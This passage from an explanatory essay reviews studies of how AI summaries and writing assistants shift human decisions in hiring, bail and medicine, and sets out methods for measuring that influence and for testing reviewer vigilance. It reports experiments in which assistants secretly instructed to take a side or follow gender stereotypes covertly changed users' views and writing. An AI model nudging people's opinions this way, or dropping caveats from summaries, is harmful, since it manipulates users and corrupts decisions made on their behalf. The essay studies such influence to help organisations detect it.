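The researchers then added some of the missing facts back to the summaries that had changed a judgment. Restoring caveats and other context brought back the original judgment in 37% of cases, compared with 16 to 19% for the same number of boilerplate or random facts, so missing context was one cause among several. Longer summaries helped somewhat, but even with 40 bullet points the judgments changed more often than on rereading. Telling the summarizer to keep the comparisons and caveats needed to interpret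 each point cut the rate of changed judgments from 31.5% to 21.2%. Anyone who commissions summaries can easily add this instruction. Human readers could react differently, though, since an experienced analyst may notice that an expected caveat is missing and look it up.

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had models summarise product reviews and news interviews, and used another model to label every source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the source's in 26.42% of cases. In their replies to peer reviewers, they reported that two newer models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, changed the label of more than 40% of interviews. One reviewer objected that a single label oversimplifies the many texts that mix praise and criticism. Some of the label changes may therefore reflect only a slight shift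 in the balance of a mixed text.

The researchers then asked 70 people to read either original reviews or AI summaries and say whether they would buy the product. People who read summaries said yes in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* But the researchers had chosen examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, and these are rare. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), at most 2.2% of any model's review summaries went from negative to positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less likely to buy. The 32-point gap therefore shows that badly distorted summaries can mislead readers, but it doesn't measure the effect of ordinary ones.

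*When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) describes a larger commercial test, involving real purchases, of AI summaries of hotel reviews on the travel site Trip.com. The summaries increased purchases, and users spent less of their effort on detailed reviews and more on exploring other hotels. That shift could benefit travellers, but the higher purchase rate doesn't show whether they booked better hotels or overlooked more complaints.

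### What people would otherwise have read

Organisations often didn't read everything before they had AI summaries, so these problems don't show that they should read everything now. Rickman notes that care records can span decades, and that people have come to harm because workers didn't know what was in them. Colleagues who write summaries also leave things out, and tired readers skip pages. The fair comparison is between the AI summary and what would have reached the decision maker without it.

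AI summaries can fall short of good human ones. Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarise research for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries, while the experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) tested 27 models on news and found that their summaries often contained more framing than human ones. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists gave human summaries and AI summaries from early 2025 similar scores on standard scales, but their written comments showed larger gaps in clinical relevance and depth of interpretation.

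Few hiring committees, however, have a specialist to summarise their files. Without the AI, a member would more likely skim forty files the night before. Suppose, to continue the invented example, that this member takes in 6 of the 10 favourable facts and 6 of the 10 unfavourable ones. The AI summary conveys more facts, 14 against 12, but gives a more flattering picture. If the summaries are equally flattering to every finalist, the committee will miss some warnings but may still rank the finalists correctly. It is more likely to rank them wrongly if the summaries flatter only some of them.

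When everyone on a committee relies on the same AI summary, nobody can bring up what it left out. If they each skimmed the file instead, they would probably skip different parts, and one of them might bring up what the others missed. Using more than one model may recover some of this protection. When Lee and colleagues merged summaries from two models, the share of changed judgments fell from 31.5% to 25.6%.

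An organisation can measure the difference. It could give one group of reviewers the file for as long as they would normally spend on it, a second group the AI summary, and a third a colleague's summary, then ask all of them about the same 20 facts. If the AI summary gives better results overall but omits too many warnings, reviewers could still use it alongside a check for omissions that doesn't require reading the whole file. The system in *OmitEHR* is designed to flag important sentences that a summary lacks, up to a limit that the user sets. A short list of such sentences beside each summary would let the committee see that the colleague had taken over the harder project, and decide for itself whether that mattered.

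## Testing whether AI help changed the outcome

An edit or summary can misstate what someone wrote and still not change the outcome for the person concerned. The committee may have interviewed the candidate, or its members may have learned to read "ready" from any manager as "probably ready". In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) sent AI feedback to randomly chosen reviewers at a large machine-learning conference. Of those who received it, 26.6% revised their reviews, but acceptance rates did not differ significantly between papers whose reviewers got feedback and papers whose reviewers did not.

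How much AI changed a text is a poor guide to whether it changed the outcome. Researchers can't rerun a real decision without AI, so they have to estimate what would have happened. They withhold AI help from some cases at random, show different versions of a text to similar readers, or ask people for a judgment before showing them the AI's version.

### Withholding help at random

In the simplest experiment, a coin toss decides whether the signer gets AI help with each case. The two sets of cases are then alike on average, so a difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce must come from the help. This method covers every way the AI could affect the outcome, including by changing the signer's own thinking, and it works on real decisions.

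A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran such an experiment. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature alone or to require cash bail. In randomly selected cases, the judge saw a risk score and recommendation that an algorithm calculated largely from the person's age and criminal history. *Man and machine* (2026) calls this the first randomised field trial of how AI risk assessments affect judicial decisions. The design would work equally well for a drafting assistant, although this algorithm wrote no text.

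The weak point of giving AI help in only some cases is that the same person decides the cases with and without it. Raji and Liu (2025) note in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that people like to decide consistently. A judge who sees a score in only half the cases may ignore it altogether, or may work out what drives the scores and apply that to the other half. Either way, the measured effect shrinks. One of their models, which is theoretical and not an observation of real judges, assumes that a judge follows the algorithm only if it has appeared in more than a certain share of past cases. If that share is 60%, an experiment that shows the score in half of the cases would probably find little or no effect, even though the judge would follow every recommendation after a full rollout.

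Experiments also support the other kind of spillover, from assisted to unassisted cases. In Vicente and Matute's *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who did a simulated medical classification task with help from a biased AI kept making its errors after the help stopped. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* adds that people could do this task well unaided and that the AI's mistakes were noticeable, so the participants could have avoided them. Similarly, a manager who has polished thirty assessments with AI may start leaving out "probably" on her own, so a thirty-first written without AI would no longer be a clean comparison.

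Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, prove that when outcomes steadily improve or worsen with exposure to the algorithm, randomising each case gives a biased estimate of the effect of a full rollout. The remedy is to randomise people instead. Only 51 of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with repeated exposure.

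One proposed design gives some people help throughout and others none, while the rest start or stop on staggered dates. This splits the total effect into an immediate effect, from using the help for the first time, and a habituation effect, from having used it all along. Suppose an assistant raises the share of correct decisions by 4 points on first use, but by only 1 point among people who have used it for a year. The habituation effect is then −3 points, and a one-day trial would have greatly overstated the long-term benefit. If people who stop using the assistant then make worse decisions than colleagues who never had it, they have lost some skill. This design needs more participants, because fewer of them contribute to each comparison.

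Participants also have to follow the experiment's rules. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial of reviewing policies in which 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under a ban on AI had used it anyway. Such a trial measures the effect of permitting AI, which may be much smaller than the effect of using it.

### Showing similar readers different versions

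An employer can test the effect of editing the manager's sentence more directly. It takes past assessments for which it has both the original and the polished text, puts each version into an otherwise identical file, and randomly assigns the files to people like those on its committees. They all answer the question the committee faced. Any systematic difference between the two sets of answers comes from the edit.

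*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) used random assignment of this kind to study how readers perceive writers. Each reader rated ten paragraphs, randomly assigned from a pool that included both the revised and unrevised versions of any AI paragraph a writer had revised. Nobody mentioned AI to the readers or told them who wrote the paragraphs. A reader who suspects AI may react to that suspicion rather than to the words.

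The test isolates an edit's effect on readers. It will miss the edit's effect on the writer, who may come to believe the polished sentence and repeat it when the committee calls. It can also exaggerate the effect on readers if they see only the assessment. A real committee has a CV and an interview as well, so test readers should get the rest of the file too.

One person shouldn't normally judge both versions of a case, because the memory of the first will affect the second judgment. A long gap between the two judgments helps. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants labelled medical images with and without AI in random order, 28 days apart, and the analysis detected no carry-over. But 17 of the 68 participants did not return for the second session, and people who drop out may differ from those who stay.

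The participants also know they are in a study. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) examined 19 studies of how people change their behaviour under observation. *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions* summarises the review as finding that the effect certainly exists, but that little is known about its size. Readers who feel watched will probably read more carefully than a committee on its fortieth file, and notice that two small projects are weak evidence for "ready". On the other hand, they face no consequences if they choose badly. An employer can reduce the problem by mixing the test files into ordinary work, with the readers' general consent, though the results must not affect real candidates.

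### Recording a judgment first

A teacher could write down a mark, look at the AI's suggestion, and then give a final mark. Because the same teacher marks the same essay twice, differences in strictness between teachers don't affect the comparison, and the organisation can see which marks changed. This is easy to build into routine work.

However, recording a judgment can change the decisions that follow. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw an AI system's conclusions together with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing those conclusions, and they then revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed.

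Judged by those revisions, the AI had hardly any influence. But when it flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its conclusions from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% of the time for those who first recorded their own. The before-and-after comparison would therefore have understated the AI's influence in ordinary use, where nobody records a conclusion beforehand. The evidence is only suggestive, since the groups were small and the difference would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

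Requiring people to make a first judgment before they see AI output may protect their independence, but it may equally entrench their mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate first, but leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance or reinforces a wrong estimate. An organisation can test this by asking only a random half of its people for a first judgment. It should also have some people reconsider their judgment without AI, because a second look alone can change it.

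### Weight of advice

Psychologists have a standard measure of how far advice moves someone. In the usual procedure, which *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes, a participant estimates a quantity, such as the year in which the Suez Canal opened, sees an adviser's estimate, and may then revise. The *weight of advice* is the fraction of the distance to the advice that the person covers:

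(final − first) / (advice − first).

Suppose a teacher gives an essay 62, sees that the AI suggests 70, and settles on 68. The weight given to the AI's advice is (68 − 62) / (70 − 62) = 6/8 = 0.75. It would be 0 if the teacher had kept the original grade and 1 if the teacher had adopted the AI's.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an average weight of 0.51 for pathologists who had AI estimates, and *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports 0.38 for forecasters who received recommendations from an enterprise AI system. The weight measures the fraction of the gap between the first judgment and the advice that a person closed, not the size of the change. A teacher who moves from 69 to 70 on advice of 70 scores 1 for a change of one mark, while one who moves from 40 to 55 on the same advice scores 0.5 for a change of fifteen marks. The formula also divides by zero when the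 first judgment already equals the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* left out such cases, although advice that confirms a hasty first judgment may stop a person from thinking again.

The measure works poorly for polishing. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that research in this tradition typically involves a discrete piece of advice that a person can accept or reject. An edit contains no explicit advice, and the manager's assistant didn't suggest a rating or recommend a hire, so there is no number to put in the formula.

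Weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves from a first judgment toward the advice, is useful when an assistant proposes a mark or a ranking. For edits and summaries, it is better to compare the decisions of people who read different versions. If readers scored the original sentence, the AI's version and the submitted version, the weight would be 1 even if the manager's own opinion never changed, because the manager submitted the AI's version unchanged. The committee's decision did change, but the committee had no first judgment to measure that change from.

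### Shifts that cancel

That comparison can go wrong too, if it looks only at averages. In the Dane County trial, the judge required cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the score and 25.6% with it, which suggests that the score had no influence. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, also compared the judge's decisions with the algorithm's recommendations, and found that agreement was 5.6 points higher when the judge could see them. Splitting their counts by recommendation shows what happened:

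| Algorithm's recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Release on a signature | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| All cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge became harsher towards people for whom the algorithm recommended cash bail and more lenient towards the rest, and the two shifts almost cancelled out.

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that an ordinary experiment can set limits on the share of people harmed by a change but, except in special cases, cannot measure it, because each person is in only one condition. If half of the people in each condition get a good result, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have reversed everyone's result.

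A case file has an advantage over a patient here, since an organisation can copy it and give it to several people. Suppose that a case passes with chance *p* when a randomly chosen decider judges it without AI, and with chance *q* when the decider has AI help. Two deciders disagree if one passes the case and the other fails it. For two independent deciders without AI, the chance of this is 2*p*(1 − *p*), and for two with AI it is 2*q*(1 − *q*). For one of each, it is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Now subtract the average disagreement within the two conditions from the disagreement between them:

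*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) − [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] = *p*² + *q*² − 2*pq* = (*q* − *p*)².

Averaged over many cases, the disagreement between conditions minus the average disagreement within them equals the mean of (*q* − *p*)². Because a square is never negative, a shift up in one case can't cancel a shift down in another.

For example, suppose that two deciders disagree on 20% of cases when neither has AI help, 16% when both do, and 22% when only one does. The average of the first two rates is 18%, and subtracting it from the third gives 0.22 − 0.18 = 0.04. The square root of 0.04 is 0.2, so AI help typically shifted a case's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. This figure is a root mean square, which gives large shifts extra weight.

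This result is easy to miss because the AI also made the assisted deciders more alike, which lowers the disagreement one should expect. Someone who compared the 22% only with the 20% of ordinary human noise would think the AI had done almost nothing. In an extreme example, two cases each have a 50% chance of passing without AI, and help moves one to 70% and the other to 30%. The average pass rate stays at 50%, and an assisted and an unassisted decider disagree half the time, as often as two unassisted ones. The AI's influence shows up only in the lower disagreement between assisted deciders, which is 42%.

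Organisers of research conferences have measured disagreement within one condition by sending the same papers to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that in 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. In a 2021 repeat, disagreement was only 16.0% when the analysts counted certain borderline recommendations as consistent. An employer that uses the formula must therefore define disagreement the same way throughout.

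The deciders also have to work separately and be randomly assigned to get AI help or not. Otherwise, a few strict people in one condition will look like an effect of the AI. If all the assisted deciders read the same polished text, the result describes only that text. To measure the effect of the assistant itself, each decider needs a fresh version from it, and differences between versions count as noise. The test can't detect effects that cancel out within a single case. If an edit wins over some readers and puts off just as many others, *p* and *q* are equal.

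An easier check is to group cases by which outcome the AI's input favored, as in the bail table. For edits, the groups can come from the claim-by-claim comparison. If candidates do better after edits that made their assessments firmer and worse after edits that added doubt, the edits are affecting outcomes, even if the overall hiring rate hasn't changed.

### How many cases it takes

Small experiments often find no significant difference because they could hardly have found one. A standard approximation for the number of cases needed in each condition is

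*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *P*(1 − *P*) / *d*²,

where *P* is the pass rate and *d* is the shift to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real. With a pass rate of 50%, a 20-point shift takes about 100 cases per condition and a 10-point shift about 390. Detecting a 2-point shift takes about 9,800, which is more than most employers will ever have, though a shift of that size can matter to an organisation that makes many decisions.

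Even very large trials can miss small effects. Thakkar and colleagues assigned a third of 11,553 papers to a group without feedback, and found acceptance rates of 32.3% with feedback and 30.8% without. A trial of that size and split has at least an 80% chance of detecting a shift only if the shift is about 2.6 points or more. The result is good evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out one of 2 points.

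Randomising people avoids spillover but requires more cases. The formula assumes that cases are independent, which they aren't if one person decides many of them. If each decider handles 50 cases, and the outcomes of one decider's cases correlate at only 0.05, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. Each condition then needs about 34,000 cases instead of 9,800, and nearly 700 deciders.

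Giving both groups the same files reduces the sample needed, because differences between files no longer add noise. If an assisted and an unassisted decider disagree on 22% of files, as in the earlier example, detecting a 2-point shift takes about 4,300 files, each judged once with AI and once without, again assuming the judgments are independent.

Detecting shifts that cancel out takes many more cases than detecting a shift in the average. If every case is close to a coin toss, detecting a typical shift of 20 points with the disagreement formula takes roughly 900 cases with four deciders each. Because the formula squares the shift, detecting a 10-point shift takes about sixteen times as many. Most organisations will be able to detect only strong influence with the disagreement test, and grouping the cases by the direction of the edit is more practical.

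### Whether the change was an improvement

None of these tests shows whether the AI's help improved decisions. Judging that requires a standard that doesn't depend on the AI or on the decisions being tested. Greater agreement among decision makers isn't enough, because people who read the same misleading summary will also agree more often.

Fogliato and colleagues had an independent standard for judging the diagnoses. Between 10 and 13 other radiologists had labelled each X-ray independently, and a finding counted as present if at least half of them had seen it. For the findings on which experts should disagree least, showing radiologists the AI's conclusions at once, instead of after they had made a provisional diagnosis, raised accuracy from 94% to 96% when the AI was right and lowered it from 66% to 62% when the AI was wrong. Showing the conclusions at once gave the AI more influence but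 hardly improved overall accuracy, which was 91% compared with 90%.

In hiring and bail, the standard is harder to find because the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. An employer sees how the people it hired perform, but not how those it rejected would have performed. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment avoids it when comparing decisions with and without AI.

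The reasoning is easiest to follow in a hiring example. There are two kinds of error: rejecting someone who would have done well, and hiring someone who does badly. Write *R* for the share of applicants rejected, *H* for the share who are hired and do badly, and *B* for the share who would do badly if hired, including those the employer turned away. The rejected applicants who would have done badly make up *B* − *H*, so those wrongly rejected make up *R* − (*B* − *H*). Adding the bad hires gives a total error rate of

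*R* − *B* + 2*H*.

Nobody knows *B*, but random assignment makes it the same on average in both conditions, so it cancels out when one error rate is subtracted from the other. Suppose a company hires 100 of every 1,000 applicants with or without AI, and 30 of the hires do badly without AI but only 20 with it. The AI has then prevented 10 bad hires and 10 rejections of people who would have done well, a total of 20 errors per 1,000 applicants. The method assumes that the AI affects performance only through the hiring decision, so it would fail if recruits worked harder because they knew the AI had recommended them.

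When Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to the bail trial, they found that the score did not change the judge's rate of wrong decisions. The judge was right not to follow the algorithm more closely. Relying on it alone would have produced more errors in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes, largely by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble.

For an employer, the natural standard is performance on the job a year or two later. Sales figures or completed projects could measure this, if they suit the job. Written performance reviews are less reliable if managers polish them with the same assistant, because a tool that makes every candidate sound ready may also make everyone who was hired look successful.

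## Testing whether the person still checks and decides

An experiment can show that AI help changes who gets hired without showing whether the managers who signed off intended that change. When the AI is right, a manager who weighs each of its edits looks the same as one who approves everything, because both accept its output. Telling them apart requires seeing what each does when the AI is wrong.

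### Why the usual signs mislead

The *override rate* is the share of AI outputs that a person rejects or substantially changes. It is easy to calculate from a system's logs but hard to interpret. Suppose managers override 3% of edits. If 3% of the edits are bad, the managers may be catching every one, but if 10% are bad, at least 7 bad edits in every 100 go out under their names. A drop in the rate is also ambiguous, because it can happen when the AI improves or when reviewers get tired.

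A high override rate doesn't prove that people are checking well. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) examined 1,570 AI-drafted replies to patient messages, of which clinicians used only 132. An automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft in those they used and 0.69 in those they discarded, so they seem to have picked the better ones. But a few kinds of serious omission were slightly more common in the used drafts. The largest difference, 1.1 percentage points, was for failing to escalate a patient's care. That amounts to only one or two drafts and could easily be chance, but an override rate of over 90% wouldn't reveal whether clinicians were missing such errors.

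Another common sign is how much people edit. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* lists edit distance, a count of the changes between draft and final text, among the usual measures of how clinicians use AI drafts. Edit distance gives a rewritten greeting more weight than a restored "probably", even if the "probably" matters more to the meaning. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, 1,501 people received AI-written paragraphs on political questions, with instructions to edit them until they reflected their own opinions. They made changes only 23% of the time, and most were small. This didn't necessarily mean that the paragraphs were accurate, since readers judged the writers to be 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme, on a 100-point scale, than when they read paragraphs the writers had written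 themselves. Most of the writers had said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme.

Time spent reviewing is a better sign, but mainly when it is very short, because nobody can check a thirty-page draft in ten seconds. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analysed logs of 1,291 people writing about social media, some of them with an assistant that argued for one side. Those with the assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. They spent at least 37 to 42 seconds of roughly four minutes evaluating its suggestions. So they were reading what they accepted, yet their essays still shifted towards the topics the assistant raised. Bhat and colleagues conclude from interviews that the writers had largely stopped asking what they thought about the question and were asking whether they agreed with the suggestion. Someone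 can spend a long time deciding whether they agree with a suggestion without considering what it leaves out.

The 19 interviewees generally felt in control because they could always reject or change the text. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of suggested criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Another started accepting suggestions without reading to the end of the sentence. People who can change a text don't always do so, which is also a reason for caution when recruiters say they feel in control of AI-assisted hiring or judges say they check their AI drafts.

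### How to plant errors

A *seeded-error test* puts known errors into AI output and counts how many the reviewer catches. Ordinary logs don't show how many errors there were to catch.

The planted errors, such as a deleted hedge, a reversed reason or a missing caveat, should resemble the AI's real ones and matter to the outcome. Each needs a right answer that the reviewer could find. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) altered 34 of an AI system's scores for teaching videos by at least two points on a five-point scale, then asked experts to review them. They left 8 of the 34 out of the analysis because the experts had no clear consensus on the right score or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. Without this screening, an honest disagreement would count as a missed error.

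Omissions are harder to plant. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed facts from notes of medical consultations. Of their attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 44% failed their checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Similarly, deleting a missed deadline from one paragraph of a hiring summary doesn't test whether the person still checks if another paragraph mentions it.

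Testing whether the person notices omissions is worth the trouble, especially if an organisation uses a second AI to check the first, because AI checkers often miss them. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI reviewers on them for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* The best system caught 71, and the seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. Fox and colleagues tested whether AI checkers could tell a note with an omission from the complete version, and the checkers performed close to chance. They did better when they listed the facts in the consultation and looked for each one in the note, but the most sensitive method still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

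People may not share this weakness. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that a lawyer can't find a missing precedent by reading an AI draft and would have to redo the research. But Fox and colleagues point out that physicians in an earlier planted-error study caught omissions about as often as factual errors. The physicians could compare the draft with the patient's message and their own training. What reviewers can catch depends on what they can compare the draft with, so a test should give them only the material they normally get. If a committee usually reads only the summary, giving it the full file for the test will make its checking look better than it is.

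The next choice is how often to plant an error. Published tests tend to plant many, such as 4 in 18 drafts or 12 in 40 images. A reviewer who sees an error in every fourth draft may soon learn to look for more. A rate closer to the AI's real one, perhaps 2%, gives a more realistic result, but planting 20 errors then requires 1,000 reviews. Most organisations would have to pool results from their reviewers to reach that number, so they couldn't tell how well each person checks.

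No planted error should reach a real decision. It is safest to use closed or invented files and mix them into the ordinary queue so that reviewers can't pick them out. If a tester uses live files, the system must hold each decision until the signer has learned of the error and decided again from the correct text. Quietly restoring the text after approval isn't enough, because the signer judged the wrong version. Somebody outside the team should keep a list of every planted error, so that none stays in a person's record. Reviewers should agree in advance to occasional tests, even though this may make them more careful. Dong and colleagues told their experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

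Scoring should record separately whether the person noticed a change and whether they acted on it, since a manager may see that "probably" has been removed and decide not to object. Dong and colleagues recorded both how far each expert agreed with the AI's score and whether the expert's own score moved towards it. The test also needs unaltered items, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so we can't tell whether the best system's 71 catches came with a few false alarms or hundreds.

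A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch 8 of 20 planted errors, the observed catch rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. Narrowing the interval to about 10 points either side of the estimate requires more than 90 planted errors, and even more if only a few people review them all.

Even a rough catch rate makes it possible to estimate from the override rate how much bad output gets through. If reviewers never reject good output, the override rate equals the AI's error rate multiplied by the catch rate. An override rate of 3% and a catch rate of 40% imply that 3% / 0.40 = 7.5% of outputs are bad, and that 4.5% are bad and get through. Across the interval for the catch rate, the share that gets through ranges from about 2% to 13%. These estimates assume that the planted errors are as easy to spot as the AI's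 own. If the planted errors are easier to spot, the true share is higher.

### What reviewers caught

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a test of this kind by Biro and colleagues (2025). In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians each reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and could edit them before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a typo in a drug's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

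At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and the average physician missed two-thirds of them. Only one physician corrected them all. Yet 90% said afterwards that they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought them safe to use.

The study also shows why counting edits is a risky way to measure checking. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged, while at least 65% missed each error. So at least a fifth of the physicians edited each faulty draft but left the error in. An office that treated edited replies as checked would have included these.

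But all 20 physicians worked from drafts, so nobody knows how many would have made the same mistakes without one. Some might not have known the current vaccination guidance. Four errors are also too few to show which kinds are hardest to catch, and no patient was at risk. The result is good evidence that review by a qualified person can fail often, but weaker evidence that the AI caused the failures.

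A study by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, comes closer to isolating the effect of the AI's suggestion. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps combine the benefit of good suggestions with the harm of bad ones, so they overstate the harm alone. Still, even the very experienced radiologists rated most images wrongly when the suggestion was wrong, and they would very likely have done better with no suggestion.

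The experts in the EduPanel study did better. Given a random planted error and a random correct AI score, they agreed less with the error about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They had watched each video and recorded their own scores before they saw the AI's, and had been told to verify the AI's scores rather than copy them. Either could explain why they were more critical, and so could the size of the planted errors. On the unaltered scores, their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment.

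### Assistants that take a side

An AI can also influence a text without making an error that a reviewer could catch, by repeatedly suggesting reasonable sentences that favour one side. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), with 1,506 people and GPT-3, a forerunner of today's models. Participants wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the others had an assistant that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for or against.

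People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Haste explains part of the effect on the posts. The effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still about half as large among those who took four to six minutes. Few people noticed the slant. Among those who already shared the assistant's view, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

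*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues on 2,582 people. In one, people wrote about standardised testing in schools with an assistant that favoured it. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side than those of people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. The other experiment covered four topics, including the death penalty, and measured opinions weeks beforehand. People who used the assistant again moved towards its side, while people without it did not.

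The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% of participants in the testing experiment who accepted none of the suggestions. This comparison isn't random, because people chose whether to accept. But Jakesch and colleagues found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with the assistant, so those who accepted none probably started out further from its position. That would make the shift look smaller than it was. For an organisation, this means that AI may have affected the judgment in a document that contains no AI text.

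About three-quarters of the people with the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their views. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, writers had to acknowledge a pop-up about how AI can distort a text before editing and again before choosing a version, but they edited no more than people who saw no warning. So a line of small print telling managers to check AI output carefully will probably achieve little.

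These experiments measured opinions on public questions shortly after the writing. *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to a job assessment. In the study, 123 students each wrote a career plan for another student from a short biography, whose male and female versions differed only in name and pronouns. Some wrote alone, some had a neutral assistant, and some had an assistant with hidden instructions to follow gender stereotypes. The researchers then measured the share of sentences in each plan that described the person as independent, ambitious or successful. That share was higher for men by 12 percentage points among students who wrote alone, 3 with the neutral assistant and 24 with the biased one. The biased assistant mostly weakened the plans for women and left those for men much as they were.

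The researchers also had each version of the model write essays by itself. In those essays, the biased instructions widened the gap by about 32 points compared with the neutral ones. In the students' essays, the difference between the two assistants was 21 points, so about two-thirds of the added bias remained. This estimate is rough because the students never saw the model's own essays. An employer could use the same design, with invented candidates, to measure how much of a known bias its managers remove. The neutral assistant may also have reduced the students' own stereotyping, though in a sample this small the difference between 12 and 3 points could be chance.

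We can't assume shifts of this size with ordinary assistants, which don't have secret orders to take a side. But the problem doesn't depend on such orders, because ordinary versions of Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek made political writers seem more confident and more extreme.

### Whether a text still feels like one's own

People who sign an AI-assisted text often defend it by saying that it expresses what they think. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* compared a similar impression, about style rather than opinion, with a measurement. Its 81 participants wrote some personal texts alone, such as wedding vows or apology letters, and revised AI drafts of others until they thought the drafts sounded like them. A program then scored how similar the texts were in style.

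Revising brought the drafts closer to each person's own writing, but by the program's measure they were still much closer to AI text than to what the same people wrote alone. Yet the participants rated the revised drafts and their unaided writing as equally representative of their style. Their ratings of individual texts had a correlation of only 0.244 with the program's scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

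The participants may have been right and the program wrong, since it compared vows with apology letters and may have picked up punctuation habits that nobody cares about. Many writers in the political study preferred the AI's paragraph, saying it reflected their opinion better than their own attempt did. This is quite possible for people who find writing hard. So a signer's feeling of ownership is poor evidence that the AI contributed little, and traces of AI style are poor evidence that the judgment isn't the signer's. A record of the signer's judgment from before they used the AI would be more useful than either.

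### When it makes sense not to check

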